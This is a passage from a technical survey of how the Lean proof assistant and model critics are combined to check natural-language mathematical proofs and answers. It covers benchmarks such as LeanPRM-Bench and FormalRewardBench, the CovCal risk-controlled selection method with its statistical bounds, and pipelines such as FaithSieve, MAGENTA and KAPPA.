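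One of the eight proofs shows that it can be hard to tell which verdict is right. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. For each number, the proof records whether the exponent of each of the nine primes below 25 is even or odd, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. According to Step 5, any $n$ such numbers contain at least $(n - 512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns.

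Lean failed at step 5, and the researchers say the argument as written does not justify the count. But it seems to, because as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so one can set that pair aside and repeat.

The problem is in step 6, which represents matching pairs by the square roots of their products, as if each pair had its own root. Two pairs can share a root, since $1 \cdot 36 = 4 \cdot 9 = 6^2$. The Lean code for step 5 already counted roots instead of pairs, which may be why Lean stopped at step 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the proof, first objecting at step 6. They may have found its actual gap, but the benchmark scores both as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step.

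The unfinished proof that ends by defining $S$ is another of the eight. All four commercial critics accepted its 19 steps. Their instructions told them to mark every step after an error as incorrect, but not to mark the last step of an incomplete argument. A critic could notice that the proof never reaches its conclusion and still label each step correct. According to the researchers, the rest of the eight follow similar conventions, so exact accuracy on LeanPRM-Bench partly measures whether a critic knows the labeling rules.

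### Training critics on Lean's labels

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on these labels. On a flawed proof, let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct and $R_i$ the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The product makes it useless to give every step the same label on a proof that contains both kinds, because one of the two factors is then zero. For example, if steps 5 and 6 are wrong and the critic flags only step 6, then $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0.5$, and the reward is 0.65. On a correct proof, the step score is 1 if the critic passes every step and 0 otherwise.

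For comparison, they trained the same model with the same procedure on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps of short solutions. The benchmarks use different metrics, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Critic | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
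| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 80.7–85.4 | 47.1–48.6 | 79.8–84.9 |

The gains over the untrained model come partly from better formatting, since unreadable answers count as wrong. The model trained on PRM800K learned the same output format, so comparing it with the model trained on LeanPRM is the fairer test of the labels. The LeanPRM model scores 9.7 points higher on Hard2Verify and 9.4 higher on IMO-GradingBench. People graded the proofs in both sets, so Lean's labels taught the model something about prose proofs in general, even if a fair number of the labels are wrong.

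The scores on LeanPRM-Bench are less informative, because its proofs come from the same pipeline as the training data. The trained model matches the commercial ones there but trails them by at least 14 points on IMO-GradingBench. It also gained almost nothing on ProcessBench, where the model trained on PRM800K did much better. The researchers attribute most of that gap to ProcessBench's more tolerant rule on missing justifications, but they haven't tested this directly.

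The critic's higher accuracy on single proofs only slightly improved its choices among several. The researchers drew 16 graded proofs of an olympiad problem and had the critic pick one that it accepted. Its pick was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The gain may be small because selection cannot help much on problems where nearly all of the proofs are right or nearly all are wrong.

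The researchers did not train a critic on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs instead of short solutions. They did train Qwen3-4B to find final answers, which raised its accuracy on such problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but barely changed its score on LeanPRM-Bench, which ended at 48.3.

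### Choosing between a valid and a corrupted Lean proof

In LeanPRM the critics read prose, and Lean's verdict on the attached code may not apply to it. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, removed this ambiguity by having models judge the Lean code itself. Whether a piece of code passes Lean is a matter of fact, so every disagreement with Lean is the model's error. They built 250 pairs, each with a Lean proof that checks and one that doesn't, from MiniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems. There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of bad proof:

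- a valid proof with one small change, such as a swapped hypothesis
- a failed attempt by a prover, with added comments that defend the faulty reasoning
- Python code in place of a Lean proof
- a proof containing a mistake typical of language models
- a long, elaborate proof that fails

A model's choice counts only if it picks the valid proof in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 26 models, scored 59.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.7% and GPT-5.2 scored 39.7%. Seventeen of the models beat 25%. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models are at or below the random baseline, which is true for a baseline of 50% but not 25%. When models scored each proof separately and the valid one had to get the higher score, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70.1%.

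Some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, picked the valid proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Most of the specialized provers scored below 10%, which fits the finding in LeanPRM that practice at finding answers did not produce a critic. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that provers rarely get training in telling good proofs from bad ones.

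The Python pairs inflate some models' overall scores, because a model can choose correctly just by noticing the wrong programming language. The researchers did not run these pairs through Lean. CompassJudger-14B, a model trained to compare answers, got all 50 of them right but only 2% of the pairs with long, elaborate proofs. Without the Python pairs, its average falls to 19%, and Claude Opus 4.5's is 52%. On pairs that differ by one small change, Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 46% of the time.

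These results don't transfer directly to prose. A Lean proof can fail because of a type mismatch that no mathematician would call an error, and models are poor at predicting whether code compiles, as the "junk theorems" of Yuan and colleagues showed. The benchmark may also be biased in favor of the best model, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote or edited the bad proofs, while a DeepSeek prover wrote the valid ones. The models are also older than those in the LeanPRM tests. Still, the results suggest that it is better to run Lean than to ask a critic whether a Lean proof is complete, because Lean can check this exactly.

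### Kernel evidence and a critic on formal statements

A counterexample shows that a statement is false, whereas a failure to compile proves nothing about the mathematics. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to look for positive evidence that formal statements are wrong, and compared the results with a critic's verdicts. All 1,527 of its statements compile, and each is labeled as faithful or unfaithful to an informal original, in most cases by human reviewers. Most of the statements formalize textbook exercises.

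Their tool runs three kinds of test on each statement. It searches for a counterexample, replaces the conclusion with "false" to see whether the assumptions contradict each other, and drops each assumption in turn to see whether the theorem needs it. None of the tests uses the informal text. The critic, the open model Qwen3.5-122B, judges whether the formal and informal versions match. It gave a readable verdict on 1,487 statements. The published counts imply the following division, where a fault means a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

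| Lean's tests | Critic: unfaithful | Critic: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Found a fault | 40 | 7 |
| Found no fault | 866 | 574 |

Lean found faults in seven statements where the critic found none, and it was probably right about all seven. The human annotator's labels agree with Lean on five of them. The annotator labeled the other two faithful. Both formalize the same exercise from a number theory textbook, which asks for a proof that every non-prime $n$ other than 4 divides $(n-1)!$. Both allow $n = 0$, where Lean's truncated subtraction makes $n-1$ equal to 0, so the claim becomes that 0 divides $0! = 1$, which is false. The reference formalization excludes this case.

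Finding no fault in a statement is only weak evidence that it is faithful. Counterexamples and contradictions exposed only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, because most of the others are true and consistent but don't express the intended claim. About 110 (19%) of the 574 statements that passed both Lean's tests and the critic are unfaithful according to the labels. Counting an unnecessary assumption as a fault raises the number of flagged statements from 47 to 85, but ten of the flags are then wrong, eight of them on faithful statements with a redundant assumption.

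The critic's rejections were much less reliable on harder material. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements, but the labels supported only 40 of those flags. Critics also disagree on such statements. In *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini accepted 158 of one agent's translations and GPT-5.2 accepted 134, and both accepted 131. Labels can be wrong too. Mei and Douglas provisionally treated all 617 statements in RLM25, a set drawn from research-level formalization projects, as correct. They then ran their combined checks on the set, and experts who reviewed the flagged statements found 205 defects.

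Che and colleagues also tried adding Lean's findings to the critic's prompt, but its accuracy stayed about the same, at 84.0% with the findings and 84.5% without them. Using the findings to overrule the critic changed only the seven verdicts in the table, and improved at least five of them.

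## Accepting a formal result only when enough has been checked

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing Lean proof as no verdict. Its method, CovCal, accepts a result that Lean has proved only if Lean has also dealt with enough of the alternatives, and otherwise abstains.

A model answers the same question many times, and CovCal tries to pick out the right final answer rather than a correct proof. *FANS* (2025), an earlier system, also translates each question and proposed answer into a Lean statement and uses proofs to choose between answers. In this setting, a right answer counts as a success even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

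Many right answers never get a proof. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, had Gemini 3 Pro list eight candidate answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Their system returns the highest-ranked candidate whose Lean statement compiles, or the top candidate if none does. It picked the right answer to 79.4% of the problems. When they also required a proof, with one attempt per candidate, the figure fell to 31.4%.

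Wrong answers sometimes get a proof. The prover finished proofs for 7.3% of all MATH-500 candidates, or roughly 50 to 60 proofs per 100 problems. At most about 31 of those can be for right answers, so perhaps two in five or more were for wrong ones.

### Answer classes, coverage and margin

CovCal first groups answers that mean the same thing, such as 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4, into an answer class. Without this step, an unproved "0.5" would look like a rival to a proved "1/2". The weight $Q_c$ of a class $c$ is its share of the sampled answers. Let $T_c = 1$ if Lean elaborates at least one formal statement for the class, and let $P_c = 1$ if Lean also has a proof of one. Both are otherwise 0. Two measures then describe how much of the sampled weight Lean has dealt with:

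$$\text{typed coverage} = \sum_c Q_c T_c, \qquad \text{proved coverage} = \sum_c Q_c P_c.$$

The formal margin compares the heaviest proved class, $c^+$, with its heaviest unproved rival:

$$\text{formal margin} = Q_{c^+} - \max_{c \ne c^+,\; P_c = 0} Q_c.$$

Suppose a model gives 32 answers when asked for the probability that two dice sum to 7. The following samples and Lean results are invented.

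| Answer | Samples | Weight | Result in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 20 | 0.625 | Elaborates, but no proof |
| 1/7 | 8 | 0.25 | Does not elaborate |
| 1/12 | 4 | 0.125 | Proved |

The four samples that gave 1/12 counted three favorable pairs among 36 outcomes but left out the reverse order of each pair. The translator wrote this as `(3 : ℚ) / 36 = 1 / 12`, which is true, so Lean proved it. Typed coverage is 0.75, proved coverage is 0.125, and the margin is $0.125 - 0.625 = -0.5$. A selector that accepts any proof would answer 1/12, while a rule that requires a margin of at least 0 abstains.

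Bourigault and colleagues report a real case like this, in a problem that asks for the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in a parabola. About 28 of the 32 samples gave the right answer, $16\sqrt{3}$, but the Lean translation of that answer did not elaborate. One sample gave the wrong answer, 16. The translator turned it into the statement $16 = 16$, although its instructions forbade such identities, and Lean proved it.

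A CovCal rule sets a minimum for each of the three measures. With five possible minimums for each, there are $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ rules. Every rule also rejects a problem if Lean has proved two different answers to it, because that usually means a translation is wrong.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, deliberately look for such conflicts by putting different answers into the same formal statement and training a prover to prove as many of the resulting versions as it can. One problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs of both 3 and 6. The test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by three openly available formalizers, and 1.8% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. These are lower bounds on the share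 of unfaithful statements, since a wrong statement can still have only one provable answer.

### Why Lean's output cannot rule out the favorite

In the dice example, the statements, proofs and error messages are the same whether the right answer is 1/12, or it is 1/6 and the statement that Lean proved did not capture the question. A selector that uses only these must choose the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Bourigault and colleagues prove more generally that Lean's output alone cannot certify the chosen answer while a rival answer remains unresolved. The selector has to resolve the rival, assume that it is wrong, use outside information or abstain.

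The argument assumes that the proved statement may be unfaithful. A faithful statement that 1/12 is the only answer would exclude 1/6, whatever Lean did with the translation of 1/6. Resolving the rival answer therefore helps only if its translation can be trusted. Bourigault and colleagues don't claim that unresolved answers are usually right.

### Results on MATH-500

Bourigault and colleagues kept the 378 MATH-500 problems whose answers a program could compare. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each problem 32 times. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translated the four most common answer classes into Lean, and a fixed list of tactics searched for proofs. This search proved at least one answer for 105 problems (28%). That percentage is coverage in the sense used so far, the share of cases with a verdict. Proved coverage is a different measure, calculated separately for each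 problem.

| Proved coverage of the problem | Problems | Problems with a proof | Heaviest proved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 283 | about 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.75 or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

Bourigault and colleagues call this drop a coverage cliff. The 20% is about 2 right answers out of 10, so its Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%, while the interval for the 96% runs from 90% to 99%. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Similarly, 98% of proved answers are right at margins of 0.5 or more, compared with 10% at negative margins.

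Much of the cliff probably comes from the sampling rather than from Lean. If proved coverage is at least 0.75, the proved answer is usually the one that most samples gave, and such answers tend to be right even without a proof. If proved coverage is low, Lean has usually proved an answer that most samples did not give. A rule using only the margin, which is largely a vote count, performed the same as the full rule with all three measures.

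The formalizer produced no usable Lean statement for 741 of the 1,403 answer classes, and another 251 had statements that failed to elaborate. In one problem, 84% of the samples correctly gave 1/16 as the value of a product of four cosines, but none of the answers' Lean translations elaborated, so CovCal abstains. Harder problems were also harder to formalize, and average proved coverage fell from 0.44 at the easiest of the five difficulty levels to 0.16 at the hardest.

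### What the proofs proved

An automatic check of the 314 proved statements found that 73.6% were true and nontrivial. A manual audit of 45 examples put faithfulness much lower, at about 43% after adjusting for how common each kind of statement was. For one problem whose answer is 129, the formal statement is that some number greater than 125 equals 129, which is true but omits the condition that makes 129 the answer.

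The 43% figure is rough because one person did the audit and the estimate depends heavily on 12 examples. All six audited arithmetic identities were faithful, and all six audited statements about things like divisors or the existence of a number were unfaithful.

The standard for "faithful" also leaves some reasoning unchecked. When asked for the 2003rd odd number, the system had Lean prove that $2 \cdot 2003 - 1 = 4005$, which Bourigault and colleagues count as faithful. But the translator supplied the formula $2n - 1$, and Lean checked only the arithmetic. The proof of the false answer 1/12 in the dice example has the same form.

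The proved answer with the most weight was correct for 86% of the problems that had a proof, although fewer than half of the proofs were faithful. Many correct answers therefore had proofs that gave no evidence for them.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

CovCal's guarantee limits the selective risk, which is the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, or one minus precision. Bourigault and colleagues estimate it on a calibration set of problems with known answers. Suppose a fixed rule accepts answers to $m$ of these problems, and $k$ of the accepted answers are wrong. If the problems are independent draws and the rule's selective risk is $R$, then $k$ follows a binomial distribution with $m$ trials and probability $R$. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves this for abstention rules in general by sorting each case into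 rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \alpha.$$

If the true error rate were above $U$, a result this good would happen less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, where $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% confidence. With no errors in $m$ accepted cases, the equation for $U$ reduces to $(1-U)^m = \alpha$. Certifying an error rate of at most 15% therefore requires $0.85^m \le 0.05$. Since $0.85^{18} \approx 0.054$ and $0.85^{19} \approx 0.046$, a rule needs at least 19 accepted cases without an error.

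This calculation assumes that someone chose the rule beforehand. If a user tries 125 rules on the calibration set and keeps one that looks good, its result may be luck. The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of rules, which gives $0.05/125 = 0.0004$ for each. The chance that any of the 125 bounds fails is still at most 5%, but the chosen rule needs 49 accepted cases without an error, because $0.85^{48} \approx 0.00041$ and $0.85^{49} \approx 0.00035$. Errors among the accepted cases raise both this requirement and the one for a single rule chosen beforehand.

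| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed, one fixed rule | Cases needed, 125 rules searched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 49 |
| 1 | 30 | 64 |
| 2 | 40 | 77 |

The other way to avoid the looser bound that comes from searching over many rules is to choose the rule on separate problems. Bourigault and colleagues select it on a development set of 76 problems and test only that rule on 151 calibration problems, so $\alpha$ stays at 0.05. In one of their calibration sets, a rule accepted 35 answers, one of them wrong. The upper bound on its error rate among accepted answers is 25.7% after a search over 125 rules, but would be about 12.9% if the rule had been fixed in advance.

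A smaller search also needs fewer accepted cases to support the guarantee. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee, which ranks cases by a single score and finds the cutoff by repeated halving. For 151 cases that takes 8 tries, so 32 accepted cases without an error would be enough. Since the margin alone did as well as the full rule here, a search using only the margin might have worked nearly as well.

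### A formalizer that proves more

Bourigault and colleagues randomly divided the 378 problems into development, calibration and test sets 20 times. With the original formalizer, the search over 125 rules never produced a certificate. It had almost no chance of producing one, because only about 42 of 151 problems (28%) had a proof, and the search requires 49 accepted cases even if Lean is never wrong. Testing one preselected rule produced a certificate in 12 of the 20 divisions.

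They then replaced the formalizer with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, and kept the same sampled answers. The share of problems with at least one proved answer rose from 28% to 79%. The search over 125 rules now gave a certificate in 17 of the 20 divisions, and the certified rules accepted about 48% of the test problems with an accuracy of 0.98. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, 64% of problems had at least one proved answer, and the search gave a certificate in 13 divisions. The larger model wrote about as many statements that elaborated, but the tactics proved fewer of them. All the divisions reuse the same problems and answers, so they are not independent experiments.

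The better formalizer also led to more proofs of wrong answers. With the 8B version, Lean proved 493 answer classes across about 299 problems. If each problem has one right answer and the answers are grouped correctly, at least 194 of those proofs (39%) were of wrong answers, compared with at least 35 of 140 (25%) for the original formalizer. CovCal's accuracy of 0.98 therefore depends on its conflict and margin rules, which reject many of the extra proofs. Bourigault and colleagues did not repeat the manual audit on the additional proofs.

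### Comparison with majority sampling

The simplest alternative is to return the model's most frequent answer, which was right for 91% of the problems. Another uses the model's confidence, without Lean, to decide when to abstain. The table shows the average results on the test sets, per 100 problems.

| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, always | 100 | 91.0 | 9.0 |
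| Abstaining by confidence alone | 89.4 | 86.6 | 2.8 |
| CovCal, original formalizer, when certified | 20.9 | 19.4 | 1.5 |
| CovCal, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | about 48 | about 47 | about 1 |

Taking the most common answer has a 9% error rate, which is already below the 15% target. The Clopper–Pearson bound for that method, computed on the test sets, averaged 13.8%, so the method would usually pass the same test while answering every question. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* acknowledges in its revised abstract that abstaining based on confidence alone gives a better trade-off between risk and the share of questions answered.

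Lean may help more when the model's samples are less reliable. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on 630 competition problems. Its most common answer was right 52.9% of the time. Using Lean first and falling back on the most common answer when no answer had a proof raised this to 59.8%.

Formalization may also fail on the problems where the sampled answers are worst. In Bourigault and colleagues' experiment on 164 problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME, the most common answer was right only 40% of the time. Accepting any problem with a proof and no conflict covered about 11% of the test problems, and neither method of choosing a rule gave a certificate at a 10% target.

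*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives how often a rule must abstain in such cases. If a fraction $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the accepted answers may be wrong, the rule must abstain on at least $(\mu - \epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$ of the questions. With $\mu = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 56%, even if the rule ranks the answers perfectly. Choosing better answers is the only way to lower this minimum.

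### When the guarantee fails

The calibration problems must come from the same population as the problems users will submit. A rule certified on MATH-500 has no guarantee on AIME problems. A change in the mix of topics could also matter. The heaviest proved answer was right for 89% of algebra problems with a proof and 70% of combinatorics ones, although the samples are small. The calibration answers must also be correct, because the method counts errors by comparing answers with them.

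The formalizer, the prover, the search limits and the method of grouping answers must stay fixed once calibration begins. Someone who tries three formalizers on the same calibration set and keeps whichever passes needs a further correction for that selection, or new calibration problems. The same applies to someone who picks a new rule for each error target.

The calibration cases must also be independent, which is harder to arrange for the steps of a proof than for separate questions. *Conformal Risk Control for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations* applies a related method to single steps, using at least 185 annotated steps to limit the expected share of wrong steps that reach a researcher. It adjusts separately for steps that depend on one another. In a study with 10 machine-learning researchers and 100 derivations, its workflow cut the time to a correct proof by 41% compared with unassisted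 review.

Even when every assumption holds, the 95% applies to the procedure, not to each certificate. If a user tests 100 rules whose true error rates are just above 15%, each on new data, about five will receive certificates, all of them wrong. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate over accepted answers, so it does not make any particular answer 85% likely to be right. It doesn't cover answers from a fallback such as majority sampling.

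The calibration compares only final answers, so a right answer with a proof as empty as $16 = 16$ would count as a success.

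## Using formal evidence and model critique together

A rule that abstains, like CovCal's, leaves some cases unresolved. Three recent systems try to settle more of them by giving Lean and a model critic different jobs. FaithSieve uses Lean to test single inferences that a critic flags as suspect in a prose proof. MAGENTA pairs a Lean prover with critics that check the formal statement and interpret failures. KAPPA follows a published proof step by step in Lean and lists whatever it had to assume.

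### FaithSieve: testing suspicions in Lean

*FaithSieve* guards against silently repaired arguments by giving Lean only small claims taken from the proof, and against unfaithful statements by ignoring Lean's result unless a model judges the translation faithful. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits each step of the proof into single inferences. Its instructions forbid it to correct mistakes.
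2. The model arranges the inferences in a tree. Each node lists the facts available at that point and the current goal, as a Lean proof state does.
3. A critic scores every inference from 0 to 1 for suspicion. The system selects the earliest one scoring above 0.6 and up to six before it, because an error may become obvious only after later steps have used it.
4. The system turns the selected inferences into explicit claims. For a case split, for example, the claim may be that the cases cover every possibility.
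5. A small program checks claims that are pure arithmetic. For the others, a model writes a Lean statement and revises it until it elaborates and passes the faithfulness check, or until its budget runs out.
6. A prover tries to prove the claim if the critic thought it was probably right, or its negation if the critic thought it was probably wrong. The result is inconclusive if the prover has not finished after ten minutes.
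7. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is no such step, a model weighs all the local reports and decides.

The student's proof from the first section shows why the claims have to be small. Lean can prove the theorem, but it can also refute the student's second step, which uses the same $k$ for both numbers:

```
example : ¬ ∀ m n : Nat, IsEven m → IsEven n →
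    ∃ k, m = 2 * k ∧ n = 2 * k := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨k, h0, h2⟩ := h 0 2 ⟨0, rfl⟩ ⟨1, rfl⟩
  omega
```

The numbers 0 and 2 are both even, but no single $k$ satisfies $0 = 2k$ and $2 = 2k$.

The faithfulness score of a Lean statement combines three ratings by a model:

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}}$$

For $S_{\text{prem}}$, the model lists the assumptions the claim may use, scores how well the Lean statement preserves each one, and averages the scores. It computes $S_{\text{conc}}$ the same way for the parts of the conclusion. The holistic score $S_{\text{hol}}$ averages five ratings, which cover the inference, the objects, the direction of the implications, the roles of assumptions and conclusions, and whether the statement has real mathematical content. The direction, the roles and the conclusion must also pass the threshold separately,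 so that a statement of the converse is rejected even if its average is high.

Suppose a translator silently repairs the student's step by using two numbers, $k$ and $l$. The assumptions are unchanged, so $S_{\text{prem}} = 1$, but the conclusion is different. With invented ratings of $S_{\text{conc}} = 0.25$ and $S_{\text{hol}} = 0.75$, the score is $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. The repaired statement is true and easy to prove, so without this check the system would count Lean's proof as support for the student's wrong step.

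### Which errors fell

GPT-4o wrote the proofs in FaithSieve's two test sets, and mathematics PhD students marked the first error in each proof, if any. The direct critic in the table reads the whole proof once, and both methods use GPT-5.4. A method gets a proof exactly right if it identifies the first wrong step or correctly reports that there is none.

| Proofs | Method | Exactly right | Verdict right | FAR | FRR |
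|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 olympiad-level, 153 valid | Direct critic | 72.3% | 88.3% | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| 350 olympiad-level, 153 valid | FaithSieve | 81.4% | 93.7% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| 200 university-level, 130 valid | Direct critic | 75.0% | 87.0% | 5.7% | 16.9% |
| 200 university-level, 130 valid | FaithSieve | 84.5% | 92.5% | 8.6% | 6.9% |

Correct verdicts increased only because false rejections fell, from 33 to 14 on the olympiad set and from 22 to 9 on the university set. Each method accepted 8 of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs. On the university set, false acceptances rose from 4 to 6 out of 70, a change too small to mean much.

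The proof checker did not help catch more flaws, which fits the system's design. The system does not mark a step as wrong because of an objection alone. It also looks for evidence, such as a Lean refutation, and usually marks the step uncertain if it finds none. This probably filters out many unfounded objections, as the calibrator did in the modular method described earlier.

The direct critic was a weak baseline, however. It could reply only with "correct" or a step number, and in the university experiment its output was limited to 64 tokens. It used about 900 tokens per problem, including the problem and the proof, while FaithSieve used about 125,000, or 137 times as many.

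Extra tokens alone don't seem to explain the gain. The direct critic with five votes got 76.0% of the university proofs exactly right, as did two critics with an adjudicator. *FaithSieve* also reports a test with the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 200 reasoning problems. In that test, a direct critic with 241 votes used as much compute as the full system but scored 51.0%, while the full system scored 61.0%. All 241 votes were identical on 90 of the problems. But the test ran with the model's thinking mode off, so a strong critic that reasons at length before answering might still close part of the gap.

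Removing parts of the system shows where the gain comes from. The percentages below are for the olympiad set.

| Version | GPT-5.4, exactly right | GPT-5.4, verdict right | Qwen3.5-9B, exactly right | Qwen3.5-9B, verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4 | 93.7 | 74.0 | 89.1 |
| Direct critic | 72.3 | 88.3 | 53.7 | 76.0 |
| Tree of inferences only | 75.7 | 88.6 | 65.7 | 77.7 |
| Critic reviews single inferences, no Lean | 73.4 | 88.0 | 71.1 | 86.0 |
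| Original steps instead of single inferences | 60.9 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 77.7 |
| Faithfulness check off or loosened | 70.9 | 86.3 | 70.9 | 86.0 |

Reviewing single inferences without formal checks raised GPT-5.4's exact accuracy by only about 1 point, and adding the checks raised it by another 8. The small model gained 17 points from reviewing single inferences and 3 from the formal checks. A weak critic may mostly need help reading the proof, while a strong one benefits more from outside evidence. When the faithfulness check was loosened, GPT-5.4 did worse than the direct critic, so poorly filtered Lean results were worse than none.

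Yet the check often misses unfaithful statements. Two experts reviewed 135 statements without knowing its decisions. It had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones (65%, Wilson interval 43% to 82%). Some of the 13 had added assumptions, and others were trivial or weaker than the original claim. The check may be more useful than it appears here because its reports also guide revisions, which could remove the more obvious errors before anyone counts them.

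Most of the remaining mistakes on the olympiad set (43 of 65) were correct rejections that identified the wrong step as the error. Results also varied by subject, from 100% exactly right in linear algebra to 60% in convex analysis, although each subject has only 20 to 50 proofs.

An example in *FaithSieve* shows how narrow Lean evidence can be. A proof derives $12a - 2b = 20$ and $9a + b = 14$ and concludes that $a = 4/3$. Lean proves that this value is wrong. The accompanying explanation then gives the right value as $4/5$, which is also wrong, because adding twice the second equation to the first gives $30a = 48$, so $a = 8/5$. Lean's refutation is still valid, because it established only that $a$ is not $4/3$.

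### MAGENTA: is the mathematics wrong, or the Lean code?

Leang and colleagues' system, MAGENTA, starts from a problem instead of a finished proof. A reasoning model solves the problem, and a formalizer writes a Lean statement asserting the model's answer. The statement judge, the critic described in the first section, compares each statement with the problem before proof search. The final check requires a complete proof of the accepted statement, with the statement unchanged and no axioms added.

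The statement judge must not solve the problem itself, and its instructions require it to accept a statement that faithfully encodes a wrong answer. This makes sense because a rejection at this stage only produces another Lean statement. A wrong answer has to reach the prover before the system can send it back to the reasoning model.

When a proof fails, another call to the same critic model, the error judge, reads the problem, the solution, the Lean statement, the failed proof and Lean's error message. It returns one of two labels:

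- **Code error.** The prover gets the error message and tries again, with the same solution and statement.
- **Math error.** The reasoning model gets the whole failed attempt and solves the problem again.

When the error judge is unsure, it must choose "code error". If it misses a mathematical error, the prover may spend up to 4,096 attempts on a statement that is probably false. If it reports a mathematical error where there is none, the reasoning model rewrites a correct solution.

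The competition problem mentioned in the first section, on which MAGENTA confused $\pi^6$ with $\pi^7$, asks how many functions from a six-element set onto itself return every element to its starting point after six applications. The first solution used seven applications instead of six, concluded that only the identity works, and answered 1. The formalizer combined the problem's six applications with the answer 1, producing a false statement that the statement judge correctly accepted as a faithful translation. But the prover's file stated the theorem with seven applications, for which the answer 1 is right. A pipeline that checked only whether the file compiled might have certified the wrong answer. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the next solution gave the correct answer, 396.

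Leang and colleagues ran MAGENTA with and without its statement judge on 30 competition problems, using a reduced search. With the judge, MAGENTA certified 19 answers, all correct. Without it, MAGENTA certified 11, of which 5 were wrong. The intervals for the share of wrong certificates are 0% to 17% with the judge and 21% to 72% without it. MAGENTA certified more answers with the judge, probably because many unfaithful statements are false and so cannot be proved. These error counts include only wrong answers, not correct answers certified by irrelevant proofs.

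The evidence for the error judge is less direct. Leang and colleagues compared MAGENTA's feedback loop with sampling new proofs without using Lean's messages. The loop solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while sampling new proofs solved one. This shows that feedback helps, but it doesn't measure how often the error judge correctly identifies the source of an error.

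MAGENTA certifies answers more reliably than it certifies explanations. On the olympiad problems, the prose solution and the Lean proof did not always support the same conclusion, so Leang and colleagues added another critic to compare them.

### KAPPA: verdicts on published statistics papers

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) combines the same tools to check a paper's own proof of each numbered result. One agent writes the Lean statement and a separate Lean claim for each step of the proof. A different agent compares these with the paper before anyone tries to prove them, and the software then records a fingerprint of the statement so that later changes are visible. The prover must follow the paper's argument. If a step has no valid justification, the prover leaves a gap there and continues.

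A suspected error goes to another agent, which tries to build a counterexample in Lean, and a further agent reviews that ruling. Each result finally receives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean accepts a proof of the whole statement along the paper's route, with only the three standard axioms |
| Verified conditionally | The same, but the proof assumes listed facts, such as a cited theorem |
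| Issue recorded | A second agent has confirmed a problem in the paper's statement or proof |
| Unfinished | The check stopped, for a stated reason such as a missing library definition |

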